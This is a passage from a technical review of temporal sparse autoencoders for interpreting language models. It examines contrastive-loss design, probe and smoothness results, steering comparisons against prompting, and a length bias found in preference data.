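The linear version is the average similarity across the whole batch minus the average similarity of true neighbours. Its values at perfect matching and at collapse differ by $1 - 1/N$, which is close to the difference for the original loss when batches are large. It is therefore also a good summary of what the original loss rewards, which is making neighbours more similar than tokens from random texts.

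Most contrastive losses divide the similarities by a small number, called the temperature, before taking exponentials. With a temperature of $T$, the gap can approach $1/T$ instead of 1. Wang and colleagues use 0.1, which raises the gap for a batch of 1,000 pairs from 0.998 to 6.86. Neither the formula nor the list of training settings in the T-SAE paper includes a temperature. The code that Bhalla and colleagues released could differ from the formula, though, so their trained T-SAEs may have used one.

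The temperature affects how strongly each negative pushes on the features relative to the others, as well as the overall strength of the loss. A negative with a similarity of 0.5 pushes about 1.6 times as hard as one with a similarity of 0 when there is no temperature, and about 148 times as hard at a temperature of 0.1. A low temperature so concentrates training on the passages that are hardest to tell apart, many of which are likely to be on the same subject.

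### Steadiness against reconstruction

The high-level features are trained on two conflicting objectives. The contrastive loss falls when they stay the same at neighbouring tokens, while $\mathcal{L}_H$ falls when they better reconstruct activations that change at every token. A high-level group that didn't depend on the current word would have a low contrastive loss but a large reconstruction error.

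The earlier example, in which each activation combined a topic of strength 1 with a token of strength 3, illustrates the conflict. Suppose the T-SAE has separate features for topics and tokens, and the topic features are high-level. The token features could be in either group. Whichever group they are in, the same two features are active, so $\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}$ is zero and the sparsity is the same.

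| | Token features high-level | Token features low-level |
|---|---|---|
| High-level error $\mathcal{L}_H$ | 0 | 3² = 9 |
| Similarity between neighbours | 0.1 | 1 |
| Contrastive loss, both directions | about 1.8 higher | about 1.8 lower |

The similarity of 0.1 comes from two tokens that share a topic feature of strength 1 but have different token features of strength 3. In a large batch without a temperature, moving the token features to the low-level group lowers the contrastive loss by about 1.8 but raises the reconstruction loss by 9. With $\alpha = 1$, the total loss is therefore lower if the token features stay in the high-level group, which defeats the purpose of the division. Reversing this would require a weight above 5 on the contrastive loss.

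The result also depends on the scale of the activations. If we rescale them to length 1, the cosine similarities don't change, but squared errors shrink by a factor of ten. The added reconstruction error falls to 0.9 while the reduction in contrastive loss remains 1.8, so the token features now belong in the low-level group. We can therefore infer little from a weight of 1 about the balance between steadiness and reconstruction unless we also know how the researchers scaled the activations.

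Later versions give less weight to high-level reconstruction. Bhalla and colleagues weight $\mathcal{L}_H$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}$ equally, whereas Wang and colleagues give $\mathcal{L}_H$ a quarter of the weight of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}$. Under their settings, putting the token features in the low-level group adds only 0.9 to the loss in the example at its original scale and removes about 5.9 in a batch of 1,000 pairs. The two versions could therefore learn quite different high-level features from the same activations, so results from one are not necessarily evidence about the other.

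*Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adapts the T-SAE to video and gives high-level reconstruction a weight of only 0.1. It describes the same conflict, in which the contrastive and Matryoshka terms both compete with full reconstruction for a limited number of active features. It treats the contrastive weight and the temperature as settings that control the tradeoff between accurate reconstruction and features suited to a particular task.

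The trained T-SAEs show signs of the conflict. One feature on the steering list, number 2322, is labelled "words related to Colorado or colon". Its number places it in the high-level group, although the label suggests that it responds to spelling more than meaning. Bhalla and colleagues also found grammatical information in both groups, which they attribute to the Matryoshka training.

Despite this conflict, $\mathcal{L}_H$ keeps the high-level features tied to the activations, so they can't become arbitrary passage labels. The contrastive loss still favors a topic feature over a token feature when both would reduce the reconstruction error by the same amount, because the topic feature stays active longer. Features for common tokens with a large effect on the activation are the hardest for topic features to replace.

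### Other ways to encourage steadiness

Temporal consistency is an assumption about all the tokens in a sequence, but the standard loss compares only adjacent ones, so small changes can add up. A cosine similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees. After five such steps, the features can be at right angles to where they started and have nothing in common with them. The features could therefore keep the loss fairly low by following a phrase or a clause instead of a topic.

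Bhalla and colleagues therefore tried a variant that pairs each token with a random one fewer than 25 tokens earlier. If every distance from 1 to 24 is equally likely, the two tokens are 12.5 tokens apart on average. A feature for a two-word phrase is rarely active on both tokens at that distance. However, the variant also more strongly favors any other information that persists across tokens, and in their tests it mainly improved recovery of which passage a token came from, rather than the passage's subject.

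A simpler alternative does without negatives and penalises any change in the high-level features $\mathbf{z}_t$ between neighbours:

$$\alpha\,\lVert \mathbf{z}_t - \mathbf{z}_{t-1} \rVert_2^2$$

This penalty is zero if the high-level features are constant, including when they are never active. Halving every feature's strength cuts the penalty to a quarter, even though the features switch on and off just as often. Cosine similarity avoids this scaling problem because it ignores overall strength. Slow feature analysis avoids it by requiring each output to have a fixed variance, which plays much the same role as the negatives here.

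The squared penalty doesn't necessarily make a T-SAE collapse completely, because $\mathcal{L}_H$ still requires the high-level features to rebuild the activations. But the penalty doesn't reward the features for distinguishing one passage from another. Bhalla and colleagues used it as a baseline, and it recovered less information about subjects and passages than the contrastive loss.

The contrastive loss also needs more memory. Each batch must include the previous token's activation as well as the current one, so the same memory holds only about half as many current tokens. The table of similarities has $N^2$ entries, which adds to the memory needed for large batches. Smaller batches have fewer negatives, but without a temperature this matters little, since 100 pairs already give almost the largest possible gap. Dividing the features into more groups would increase memory use and computation.

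### Passage identity as a shortcut

As in time-contrastive learning, a text's subject is only one of several clues that help with the matching task. A feature for French text, legal formatting or a character's name could also help. So could a feature for position, since adjacent tokens are almost equally far from the start of their text and other pairs in the batch usually are not. Lubana and colleagues found that activations change systematically with position, so an SAE might be able to learn such a feature.

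Passage identity can even be more useful than subject for matching pairs. Suppose a batch has 1,000 pairs, each from a different passage, with ten passages on each of 100 subjects. If the high-level features encode only the subject, a passage on photosynthesis has the same high-level features as the nine other biology passages, all of which are negatives. The loss falls further if each passage has its own features.

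| High-level features | Loss without temperature | Loss at temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The same everywhere | 6.91 | 6.91 |
| One set per subject | 5.92 | 2.31 |
| One set per passage | 5.91 | 0.04 |

Without a temperature, encoding the subject achieves nearly all of the possible reduction in the loss, and separating passages on the same subject lowers the loss by only another 0.015. At a temperature of 0.1, separating those passages lowers it by another 2.26, about a third of the total reduction. The incentive for the shortcut is therefore weak under the printed formula but strong in the version Wang and colleagues built. The incentive would also be stronger in a collection with few subjects, because each token would have more negatives on its own subject.

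The language model and the dictionary limit how far a T-SAE can follow this incentive. The encoder's only input is the activation at one token, so its features can't identify a passage unless that activation contains information about it. About 3,300 high-level features are too few to give every document in a large collection its own feature, but combinations of features would be enough. A plant biology feature, a feature for exam questions and a feature for British spelling might together identify one passage in a batch, even though many other texts activate each of them. The loss can then reward general features and passage identity at the same time.

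Whether this counts as a fault depends on the purpose. Bhalla and colleagues say a good dictionary should recover context alongside meaning and grammar. But passage identity is a distraction for someone who wants a plant biology feature that works across textbooks. The contrastive loss has no term that favours similarity between two texts on the same subject, so any such similarity has to come from the activations and the need to reconstruct them with a limited dictionary.

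## What did the contrastive loss recover in its authors' tests?

Bhalla and colleagues trained T-SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160m and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Each T-SAE had about 16,000 features, with an average of 20 active per token, and was trained on text from the Pile. In the tests other than steering and dataset analysis, they compared each T-SAE with a BatchTopK SAE and a Matryoshka SAE of the same size and sparsity.

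The Matryoshka SAE is the more informative baseline. Its dictionary is also split into a first 20% and a remaining 80%, so it is essentially a T-SAE without the contrastive loss. Any consistent difference between the two probably comes from that loss.

### Predicting subject, passage and part of speech

The main test measured how well simple classifiers, called probes, could use a token's features to predict its part of speech and the category and number of the exam question it came from. The questions came from MMLU, a large multiple-choice collection with categories such as "Professional Medicine". Sparse probes used 1, 5, 10 or 20 features, and dense probes used all of them.

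Bhalla and colleagues report that T-SAE features predicted the category and the question number significantly better than the other SAEs' features, with little or no loss on part of speech. They found the same pattern in both models and on two other datasets, Wikipedia and the web-page collection FineFineWeb. They give the accuracies in plots instead of a table. For Gemma-2-2B, the accuracy axis for subject runs from 0.65 to 0.95 on MMLU but from 0.2 to 0.5 on FineFineWeb, so the subject of a web page was apparently much harder to predict. The datasets use different labels, which may explain some of the gap.

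The plots also include probes on the raw activations, which show what a simple classifier can recover without an SAE. In the text, Bhalla and colleagues compare the T-SAE only with other SAEs, so they claim that it keeps or isolates this information better than other SAEs do, not that it beats the raw activations. Even if a dense T-SAE probe did beat the raw-activation probes, that would prove little, because on Gemma-2-2B it has about 16,000 inputs instead of 2,304, and the encoder has already transformed the activation in a way that a simple classifier can't. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes seldom improved on ordinary classifiers in a comparison across 113 datasets.

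Bhalla and colleagues also mapped the features of the last 20 tokens of each question in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method similar to UMAP. For Pythia-160m, the T-SAE's high-level features grouped tokens by category and by question. One cluster came from a question about an 1899 poem by Rudyard Kipling. The low-level features and the Matryoshka SAE's features grouped tokens mainly by part of speech, and the raw activations showed a mixture of these groupings. This supports the premise that the model already represents subjects. But t-SNE distorts distances between clusters, so the maps are better as illustrations than as measurements.

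### What a question's category can show

This test is coarse because it uses category as a stand-in for meaning. Two questions in "High School European History" have the same label even if one is about the Black Death and the other about the Congress of Vienna. Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its claim without changing its category.

Categories differ in style as well as subject. Medical exam questions often describe a patient, and questions on formal logic contain many symbols. A feature that detects either style could predict the category without representing the subject. High accuracy therefore shows that the features carry information correlated with broad subject, but not that they capture finer meanings.

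Features that identify individual passages may also have helped the subject probes. To predict a question's number, a probe has to train on some of that question's tokens and be tested on others. If the subject probes' tokens were split the same way, features that recognised individual questions would have helped to predict their categories too. In describing the probes, the researchers don't explain how they split the tokens. A dense probe with 16,000 features could memorise many questions, although a probe with five couldn't. Testing the probes only on questions left out of training would rule out this kind of memorisation.

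### Grammar in both parts of the dictionary

The T-SAE is supposed to put meaning in the high-level features and grammar in the low-level ones. To check this, Bhalla and colleagues trained separate probes on each part of the dictionary. The high-level features contained more information about subject and passage than the low-level ones, but information about part of speech was equally spread between the two.

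In the Matryoshka SAE, the first 20% of the dictionary accounted for almost all the accuracy on all three labels. The contrastive loss therefore seems to have given the low-level features grammatical information they would otherwise have lacked, without removing it from the high-level features. We would expect this if the high-level features still have to reconstruct activations that change with every word.

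The separation is therefore one-sided. Someone studying grammar could use the low-level features and see less about the subject, but reading only the high-level features to follow the subject will still turn up grammar.

### Reconstruction and explanations

The core results show how much the contrastive loss costs on standard measures. For smoothness, lower values mean steadier features.

| Model | SAE | FVE | Share of features that ever fire | Smoothness, all | Smoothness, high-level | Smoothness, low-level | Autointerpretability |
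|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | T-SAE | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-160m | Matryoshka | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-160m | BatchTopK | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.13 | – | – | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-2B | T-SAE | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Matryoshka | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.13 | – | – | 0.83 |

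The T-SAE reconstructs activations about as well as the other SAEs, with a fraction of variance explained at most 0.01 lower. On Gemma-2-2B it also has more working features than the BatchTopK SAE, but the Matryoshka SAE has nearly as many, so the contrastive loss can't account for most of that gain.

Autointerpretability scores were the same for all three SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and slightly lower for the T-SAE on Pythia-160m. The Pythia differences of 0.02 and 0.04 are above the 0.016 that Chanin considered meaningful, though he derived that threshold from a different SAE. Llama-3.3-70B both wrote and judged the explanations, and Bhalla and colleagues call both steps highly noisy.

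This result is only weak evidence against the T-SAE, because shallow features can score as well as semantic ones. But it does rule out the simple claim that temporal consistency makes features easier to explain.

### How steady are the features?

The contrastive loss made the high-level features steadier but not the dictionary as a whole. On Gemma-2-2B, the T-SAE's high-level features score 0.10 (lower is steadier), compared with 0.15 for the matching part of the Matryoshka SAE. Its low-level features score 0.15, compared with 0.12 for the Matryoshka SAE's. Its overall score is 0.13, the same as the BatchTopK SAE's. The loss seems to have moved rapid changes from the high-level features to the low-level ones.

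The improvement looked broader in the preprint because Bhalla and colleagues listed the T-SAE's high-level score of 0.10 beside the other SAEs' whole-dictionary scores of 0.14 and 0.13. The conference version gives the scores for each part of the dictionary, which allows a fair comparison.

The smoothness score measures each feature's largest jump between neighbouring tokens, relative to how much the activation itself changes:

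$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_t \frac{|f_i(\mathbf{x}_t) - f_i(\mathbf{x}_{t-1})|}{\lVert \mathbf{x}_t - \mathbf{x}_{t-1} \rVert_2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of features that fire at least once in the text, and the final score averages $\Delta$ over many texts. Because the formula uses only the largest jump, it can miss flickering. If the model's activation changes by the same amount at every step, a feature with strengths 0, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 gets the same score as one with strengths 0, 5, 0, 5, 0, 5. Halving a feature's strength also halves its score, so weaker features look steadier.

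Bhalla and colleagues report three other measures in an appendix. Each compares fast changes in a feature with slow ones, and none depends on the feature's overall strength. The values are apparently for Gemma-2-2B, and lower values again mean a steadier feature.

| Measure | T-SAE, high-level | Matryoshka, first 20% | T-SAE, low-level | Matryoshka, other 80% | T-SAE, all | Matryoshka, all | BatchTopK |
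|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Wavelet | 3.85 | 7.94 | 13.96 | 9.17 | 8.33 | 8.09 | 8.99 |
| Eight-token average | 3.17 | 5.87 | 8.21 | 4.99 | 5.42 | 5.59 | 6.22 |

The T-SAE's high-level features are the steadiest group on all three measures. Their advantage is large on two measures but tiny on the Fourier measure, which splits each feature's activity into high and low frequencies. Over the whole dictionary, the T-SAE and the Matryoshka SAE are again very close.

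The last measure roughly indicates how long features stay active. It replaces each strength with an average over eight tokens and compares the variance before and after. The published values are above 1, so they are presumably the variance before averaging divided by the variance after. In a long text, a feature that fires on one isolated token would score about 8. A feature that fires on three tokens in a row would score about 3, and one that stays on for a hundred tokens would score close to 1.

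On this scale, the low-level features behave like isolated single-token events. The high-level average would be 3.17 if every feature lasted about three tokens, which is closer to a phrase than a topic. But it would be much the same if about 70% of the features lasted for a whole passage and the rest fired on single tokens. The distribution over individual features would show which is the case, but the appendix gives only averages.

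### Texts joined end to end

Bhalla and colleagues also joined unrelated texts and plotted the most active features at each token. One sequence combined a passage from Newton's *Principia* in Latin, an exam question on genetics and an English translation of the Bhagavad Gita. The T-SAE's five most active features included ones labelled "Non-english text" and "Worship and spiritual practices", and they switched on and off near the boundaries between the texts. The Matryoshka SAE's top five included features for the word "the" and for the ends of sentences. These fluctuated from token to token across all three texts.

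A second sequence joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, a Wikipedia article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question. The T-SAE's features again changed at the boundaries, though some kept firing in the next, unrelated text. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the model retains earlier context and that the T-SAE detects it. Some features in the other SAEs stayed on through all four texts. Such features don't help to tell the texts apart, and the contrastive loss discourages them.

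These plots are a vivid illustration but a lenient test, because the joined texts differ in language, genre and century as well as subject. A feature for Latin or formal prose would switch at the same boundary as a subject feature. Several of the labels describe style or format, such as "Formal language" and "Numbers and years". Joining two encyclopedia articles on different subjects would be a stricter test.

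### Changing the training recipe

Bhalla and colleagues retrained the T-SAE on Pythia-160m with one change at a time to find out which parts of the method matter. The table shows how each result differed from the normal T-SAE. The last three columns give changes in the accuracy of five-feature probes on MMLU.

| Change | FVE | Share that fire | Smoothness, high-level | Subject | Passage | Part of speech |
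|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random earlier token as partner | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.00 | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Half the features high-level | −0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| A tenth of the features high-level | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.02 | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Squared difference instead of contrastive loss | +0.01 | +0.06 | +0.07 | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

In the first row, pairing each token with a more distant one raised passage accuracy by 0.11, lowered part-of-speech accuracy by 0.10 and slightly lowered subject accuracy. If a text's subject is what persists over long distances, subject accuracy should have risen. The greater distance favoured features that outlast a phrase, as expected, but those features identified the passage rather than its subject.

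Increasing the share of high-level features to half the dictionary had a similar effect, raising passage accuracy by 0.09 but subject accuracy by only 0.02. Bhalla and colleagues describe this as better recovery of both meaning and context, which is accurate but doesn't distinguish the large gain from the small one. The table doesn't give results from repeated training runs, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may be noise.

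These results also bear on the concern that passage identity could inflate the subject scores. When passage accuracy rose by about 0.1, subject accuracy barely changed, so recognising individual questions doesn't seem to help a five-feature probe much in identifying their categories. This eases the concern for the sparse probes but not for the dense ones.

The squared-difference row suggests that the contrastive loss does more for subject and passage than a simple penalty on change. With the squared difference, which uses no negatives, subject accuracy was 0.07 lower and passage accuracy 0.10 lower. However, this baseline may not have worked properly. Its high-level smoothness score was 0.07 higher than the T-SAE's. Adding that to the T-SAE's score on Pythia-160m gives 0.16, which is worse than the 0.12 of a Matryoshka SAE with no temporal loss. A penalty on changes between neighbouring tokens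 should not make features less smooth. The penalty's weight may have suited the contrastive loss but not the squared difference, and the table covers only one version of this baseline.

The retraining experiments also don't vary the weight of the contrastive loss, so we can't tell from them whether a larger weight would have isolated subjects better, or how large it could get before it harmed reconstruction.

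### Absorption and a larger model

A feature that has to stay active throughout a passage might be less prone to absorption by more specific features. Bhalla and colleagues tested this with SAEBench's absorption measures, which use features for a word's first letter.

| SAE | Absorption, mean fraction | Absorption, full | Split features |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-SAE | 0.24 ± 0.16 | 0.28 ± 0.16 | 2.19 ± 1.74 |
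| Matryoshka | 0.22 ± 0.16 | 0.25 ± 0.17 | 1.96 ± 1.18 |

The paper's table shows more split features for the T-SAE, 2.19 against 1.96, although the text reports comparable absorption and "even fewer split features". The T-SAE is slightly worse on all three measures. If the ± values describe the spread over the 26 letters, the differences are too small to be meaningful. The contrastive loss probably neither helped nor clearly hurt. The test covers only first letters, so it doesn't show whether features for subjects would benefit.

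There is very little evidence from larger models. Bhalla and colleagues trained a T-SAE on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 20% of the usual number of steps and present the result only as t-SNE maps. They report trends similar to those in the smaller models. The maps show that training can start on a model of this size, but they show little about how well it works because they don't measure reconstruction, smoothness or probe accuracy. Other groups have since trained their own T-SAEs.

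### A heavier temporal loss on video

The language experiments used one weight for the contrastive loss, and it barely worsened reconstruction. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* varied the strength of a similar loss and found that it clearly worsened reconstruction. Its main experiments ran DINOv2, a model trained on still images, on 10,000 short clips of hands handling objects. The loss made features at the same position in consecutive frames similar.

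The researchers measured steadiness by autocorrelation, which is high when a feature's strength in one frame predicts its strength in the next. They also trained a simple classifier to identify the action in each clip.

| Representation | Variance explained | Autocorrelation | Action accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | – | 0.435 | 17.4% |
| Standard SAE | 0.454 | 0.277 | 19.1% |
| With temporal loss | 0.320 | 0.299 | 20.2% |
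| With temporal loss and Matryoshka groups | 0.334 | 0.360 | 20.4% |
| The same, tuned for steadiness | 0.281 | 0.462 | 20.0% |

The steadiest version raised autocorrelation from 0.277 to 0.462 but explained 38% less variance than the standard SAE. Across 29 configurations, a stronger temporal loss generally gave steadier features and worse reconstruction. The steadiest features were also steadier than the raw activations. The researchers count this as a success, but it could also mean that the dictionary smooths out changes that the model represents.

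The temporal loss may therefore have done little harm to the T-SAE on language because it was comparatively weak. The video experiments normally used a temperature of 0.1, whereas the published T-SAE formula has none, and a low temperature strengthens the loss considerably. The video version also used patches from the same clip as negatives, which are harder to tell apart than tokens from unrelated texts. Other differences between the two settings could matter too, so we can't predict from the video results how much harm a heavier loss would do on text.

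The steadier features contained slightly more usable information about actions. Classifier accuracy rose from 19.1% with the standard SAE to 20.2% with the temporal loss, a small gain but larger than the variation between training runs, which was at most 0.3 percentage points. The information was also more concentrated. Disabling the ten features that mattered most to the classifier cut its accuracy to 10.9% with the temporal loss, but only to 18.1% with the standard SAE. The exact degree of concentration is uncertain, because disabling 100 features with the temporal loss unexpectedly reduced accuracy less than disabling ten, to 16.1%.

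The study also tried smoothing a standard SAE's features after training, which would take much less compute. Accuracy fell to between 7% and 8%. But these baselines are hard to trust. A running average over frames should make features steadier and so raise their autocorrelation, but one setting left it at 0.280 and another lowered it to 0.210.

Other results show that the benefit is limited. In a test that matched clips to written descriptions, the standard SAE raised the share of correct first matches from 4.6% to 13.0%, and adding the temporal loss raised it only to 13.1%. In a middle layer of DINOv2, the loss reduced action accuracy from 11.3% to 2.4%.

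The loss also had little effect on the action accuracy of VideoMAE, a model trained on video. VideoMAE may be the closer parallel to a language model, because it processes frames together, as a language model does with tokens, while DINOv2 processes each frame separately. The researchers suggest that VideoMAE's features are already coherent over time, which leaves less for a temporal loss to add.

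## Are temporally consistent features more useful in practice?

A dictionary can score well on probes and still be of little use for changing a model's output or finding out what a dataset contains. Bhalla and colleagues tried T-SAEs on both tasks, and a later study used one to follow a model through reinforcement learning. These studies show that researchers can use T-SAE features, but they give much weaker evidence that the features work better than ordinary SAE features. It is also doubtful whether any SAE is the best tool for steering.

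### Raising a feature during generation

Steering means changing a model's activations while it writes, so that the text moves towards a chosen concept. Bhalla and colleagues encoded each activation with the SAE, raised one feature to a set strength, decoded the result and added back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Because the decoder only adds up directions, most of these steps cancel out. If feature $j$ has direction $\mathbf{d}_j$ and current strength $f_j$, raising it to $\alpha$ gives

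$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (\alpha - f_j)\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

In the earlier example with five features, raising C from 6 to 10 would turn the activation (3, 4, 6) into (3, 4, 10).

Steering therefore pushes the activation along one fixed direction. The encoder only supplies $f_j$, which matters little when $\alpha$ is large. A T-SAE can steer better only if the contrastive loss has given its features better decoder directions. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that it might steer better because steering keeps a feature active at every token, which is normal for a feature trained to stay active across tokens but abnormal for one that fires on single words. They argue that raising a single-word feature at every token mostly makes the model repeat particular tokens.

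They tested 30 features (the appendix lists 29) on Gemma-2-2B, at nine strengths from 10 to 15,000. Llama-3.3-70B gave each output two scores from 0 to 3, one for how strongly it contained the concept and one for coherence. The researchers checked the grading by hand. The baselines were their own Matryoshka SAE and the best-performing Matryoshka SAE for the same model on Neuronpedia.

Strong steering tends to bring in the concept but make the text less coherent, so the comparison is between trade-off curves. Bhalla and colleagues report that the T-SAE Pareto-dominates both baselines, so neither baseline achieves a better combination of the two grades. They show this in a plot without listing the scores.

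In one example, the prompt started with "We find". With the T-SAE feature for medical case reports at low strength, the model described a 40-year-old man with kidney failure and diabetes. At high strength, it still wrote a readable case report, about a 42-year-old smoker. With the matching Matryoshka feature, it wrote a physics abstract about electrons in a magnetic field at low strength, a sensible sentence about kidney disease in children at an intermediate strength, and a long run of repeated digits at high strength.

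Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the choice of steering strength matters less for T-SAE features, because they work over a wider range of strengths. But the same strength can have a much larger effect on one feature than on another, depending on how strongly each normally fires. Setting the strength as a multiple of each feature's usual maximum would make the ranges easier to compare. The trade-off curves depend less on this scale, although the nine strengths tested are widely spaced and could still miss a dictionary's best setting.

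### Matching features by hand

The judge graded each output against the description from the dictionary that produced that output, and the descriptions of matched features sometimes differ considerably.

| T-SAE | Matryoshka SAE | Neuronpedia Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| lighting concepts | lighting and lamps | references to light behavior and interaction in optical measurements |
| vaccines | vaccines | references to viruses, their genetic material, and related laboratory processes |
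| sports and leisure activities | sports players | phrases or terms related to sports and athletic activities |
| words related to Colorado or colon | Colorado | references to the state of Ohio |

A paragraph about a desk lamp would get full marks under the first two lighting descriptions and few or none under the third. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that the Neuronpedia descriptions are more specific, which may lower that SAE's success rate. The comparison with their own Matryoshka SAE is fairer because the two dictionaries have the same size and sparsity and more similar descriptions. Even in that comparison, "sports and leisure activities" is easier to match than "sports players". Grading all outputs in the same row against the same description would remove this problem.

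The test also includes the seven T-SAE features that appear to be low-level, and so not subject to the contrastive loss. Separate results for the high-level and low-level features would show whether steadiness helps steering, but the paper reports only the average over all of them.

### Prompting and other simple methods

Bhalla and colleagues compare the T-SAE only with other SAEs. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader comparison on instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each test used 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for GemmaScope features. A judge model graded each output from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

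| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

Prompting here means telling the model to include the concept. LoRA finetunes the model by training a small set of added weights. Difference in means takes the average activation on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and steers along the difference. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction from labelled examples and uses it both to detect and to steer a concept.

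SAE features came last in this table at every layer, and prompting scored about four to eight times as high. ReFT-r1 also steers along a single direction and did far better, so the problem is mainly with the SAE directions or their labels. Wu and colleagues plausibly attribute the poor scores in part to Neuronpedia's labels, which they say often lean towards single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. A wrong label hurts SAE steering much more than prompting, because a prompt can follow the label even when the label misdescribes the feature.

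They also tried choosing SAE features using labelled examples instead of the features' labels. This raised the concept detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance, but the average steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. A feature that detects a concept well doesn't necessarily steer the model towards it, so the T-SAE's better probe results for subjects don't imply that it steers better.

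In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut these findings. They labelled GemmaScope features for Gemma-2-9B with tags, such as "baseball", that users put on posts in eleven Stack Exchange forums. They measured the share of each post's tokens on which a feature fires, and matched the feature to the tags that this share predicted best. They then filtered out features unlikely to affect the model's output and kept the 50 best matches. When they tuned the steering strength for each feature, features labelled with tags from several forums had steering scores similar to the LoRA score from AxBench, though still below prompting.

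Part of this gain comes from easier concepts, because prompting also scored higher on the forum tags than on Neuronpedia's labels. The LoRA score is also for the old concepts. But the concept grade alone was nearly as high for feature steering as for prompting, which was not true of randomly chosen Neuronpedia features. In another test, Jørgensen and Hansen used Neuronpedia's labels for both their selected features and random ones, and the selected features steered better. The choice of features therefore matters as well as the wording of the labels.

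Their rule selects features that fire on many tokens of a post on one subject, which is close to what a T-SAE is trained to find. However, a feature can qualify by firing on as few as 5% of a post's tokens, so the selected features need not be steady throughout. The similarity to T-SAE training somewhat supports the idea that lasting features steer well, but it also suggests that researchers can find such features in an ordinary SAE. An ordinary SAE with features selected this way would be a stronger baseline than the hand-matched features in the T-SAE test.

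These scores can't be compared with the T-SAE's, because the grades and concepts differ. Prompting is also a hard baseline to beat. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that developers train chat models to follow prompts, and describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model. They think steering is most useful in research, where it can confirm that a label describes what a feature does. Current evidence favours prompting over steering for someone who only wants a model to write about a topic such as medicine.

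### Chosen and rejected answers

Finding out what is in a dataset suits an SAE better, because it doesn't require a list of concepts in advance. Bhalla and colleagues used Anthropic's preference data, in which people chose between two answers from an AI assistant. They took the first 1,000 pairs from the part about harmful requests, averaged each feature's activation over each answer, and looked for features that were stronger in the rejected answers.

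Several of the T-SAE's top 15 features fit the purpose of the data, including "crime and malicious activities", "violent or aggressive behavior descriptions" and "social issues and controversy". Others have no obvious connection with safety, such as "transition words and phrases", "quotes and speech", "phone numbers", "legal and formal language" and "the word the". For the Matryoshka SAE, the paper cites features like "specific bicycle components" and "terms related to data management", and calls them generally uninformative.

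The odd T-SAE features led the researchers to notice that rejected answers averaged 49.2 tokens and chosen ones 37.8, a difference far too large to be due to chance. In many pairs, raters preferred a short, irrelevant answer to a longer one that complied with a harmful request. The compliant answers often contained quotations and references. A model trained on these choices could learn to favor short, unhelpful answers.

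This finding is useful, but anyone could have discovered the length difference by counting tokens. The T-SAE's features prompted the researchers to consider length. They read examples and checked correlations with length before deciding what the T-SAE's odd features meant, but they describe no such follow-up for the Matryoshka SAE. Similar checks might have shown that its "Terms related to data management" feature also followed some pattern in the longer answers.

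It is harder to decide whether "legal and formal language" is a semantic feature. It belongs to the group of features that correlate more closely with the length difference than the safety-related features do. But its value can't simply reflect the number of tokens, because the researchers averaged features over each answer. A feature that fires on a tenth of the tokens gets the same value in a short answer as in a long one. For the average to rise, the longer answers must contain proportionally more of whatever the feature responds to.

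Among the examples with the largest differences, one rejected answer discusses immigration by quoting a magazine-style article at length, another quotes technical instructions for making explosives, and a third strings together statements attributed to Nazi leaders. None is about law, but all share a formal, quoted style, so the feature appears to follow style rather than a subject. It is linked to length because the longer answers contain more of this prose. The feature is neither shallow nor semantic by the definition used here. Comparing only pairs of equal length would show how much of the difference remains, and the same test would be worth running on the features for crime and violence.

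### Tracking a model through reinforcement learning

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* used a T-SAE to study how the difficulty of maths problems affects training. RLVR is a kind of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks the final results, and training makes the successful answers more likely. Problems counted as easy if the model solved them in all eight attempts, hard if it solved them in none, and medium otherwise. Training on medium problems improved the models most.

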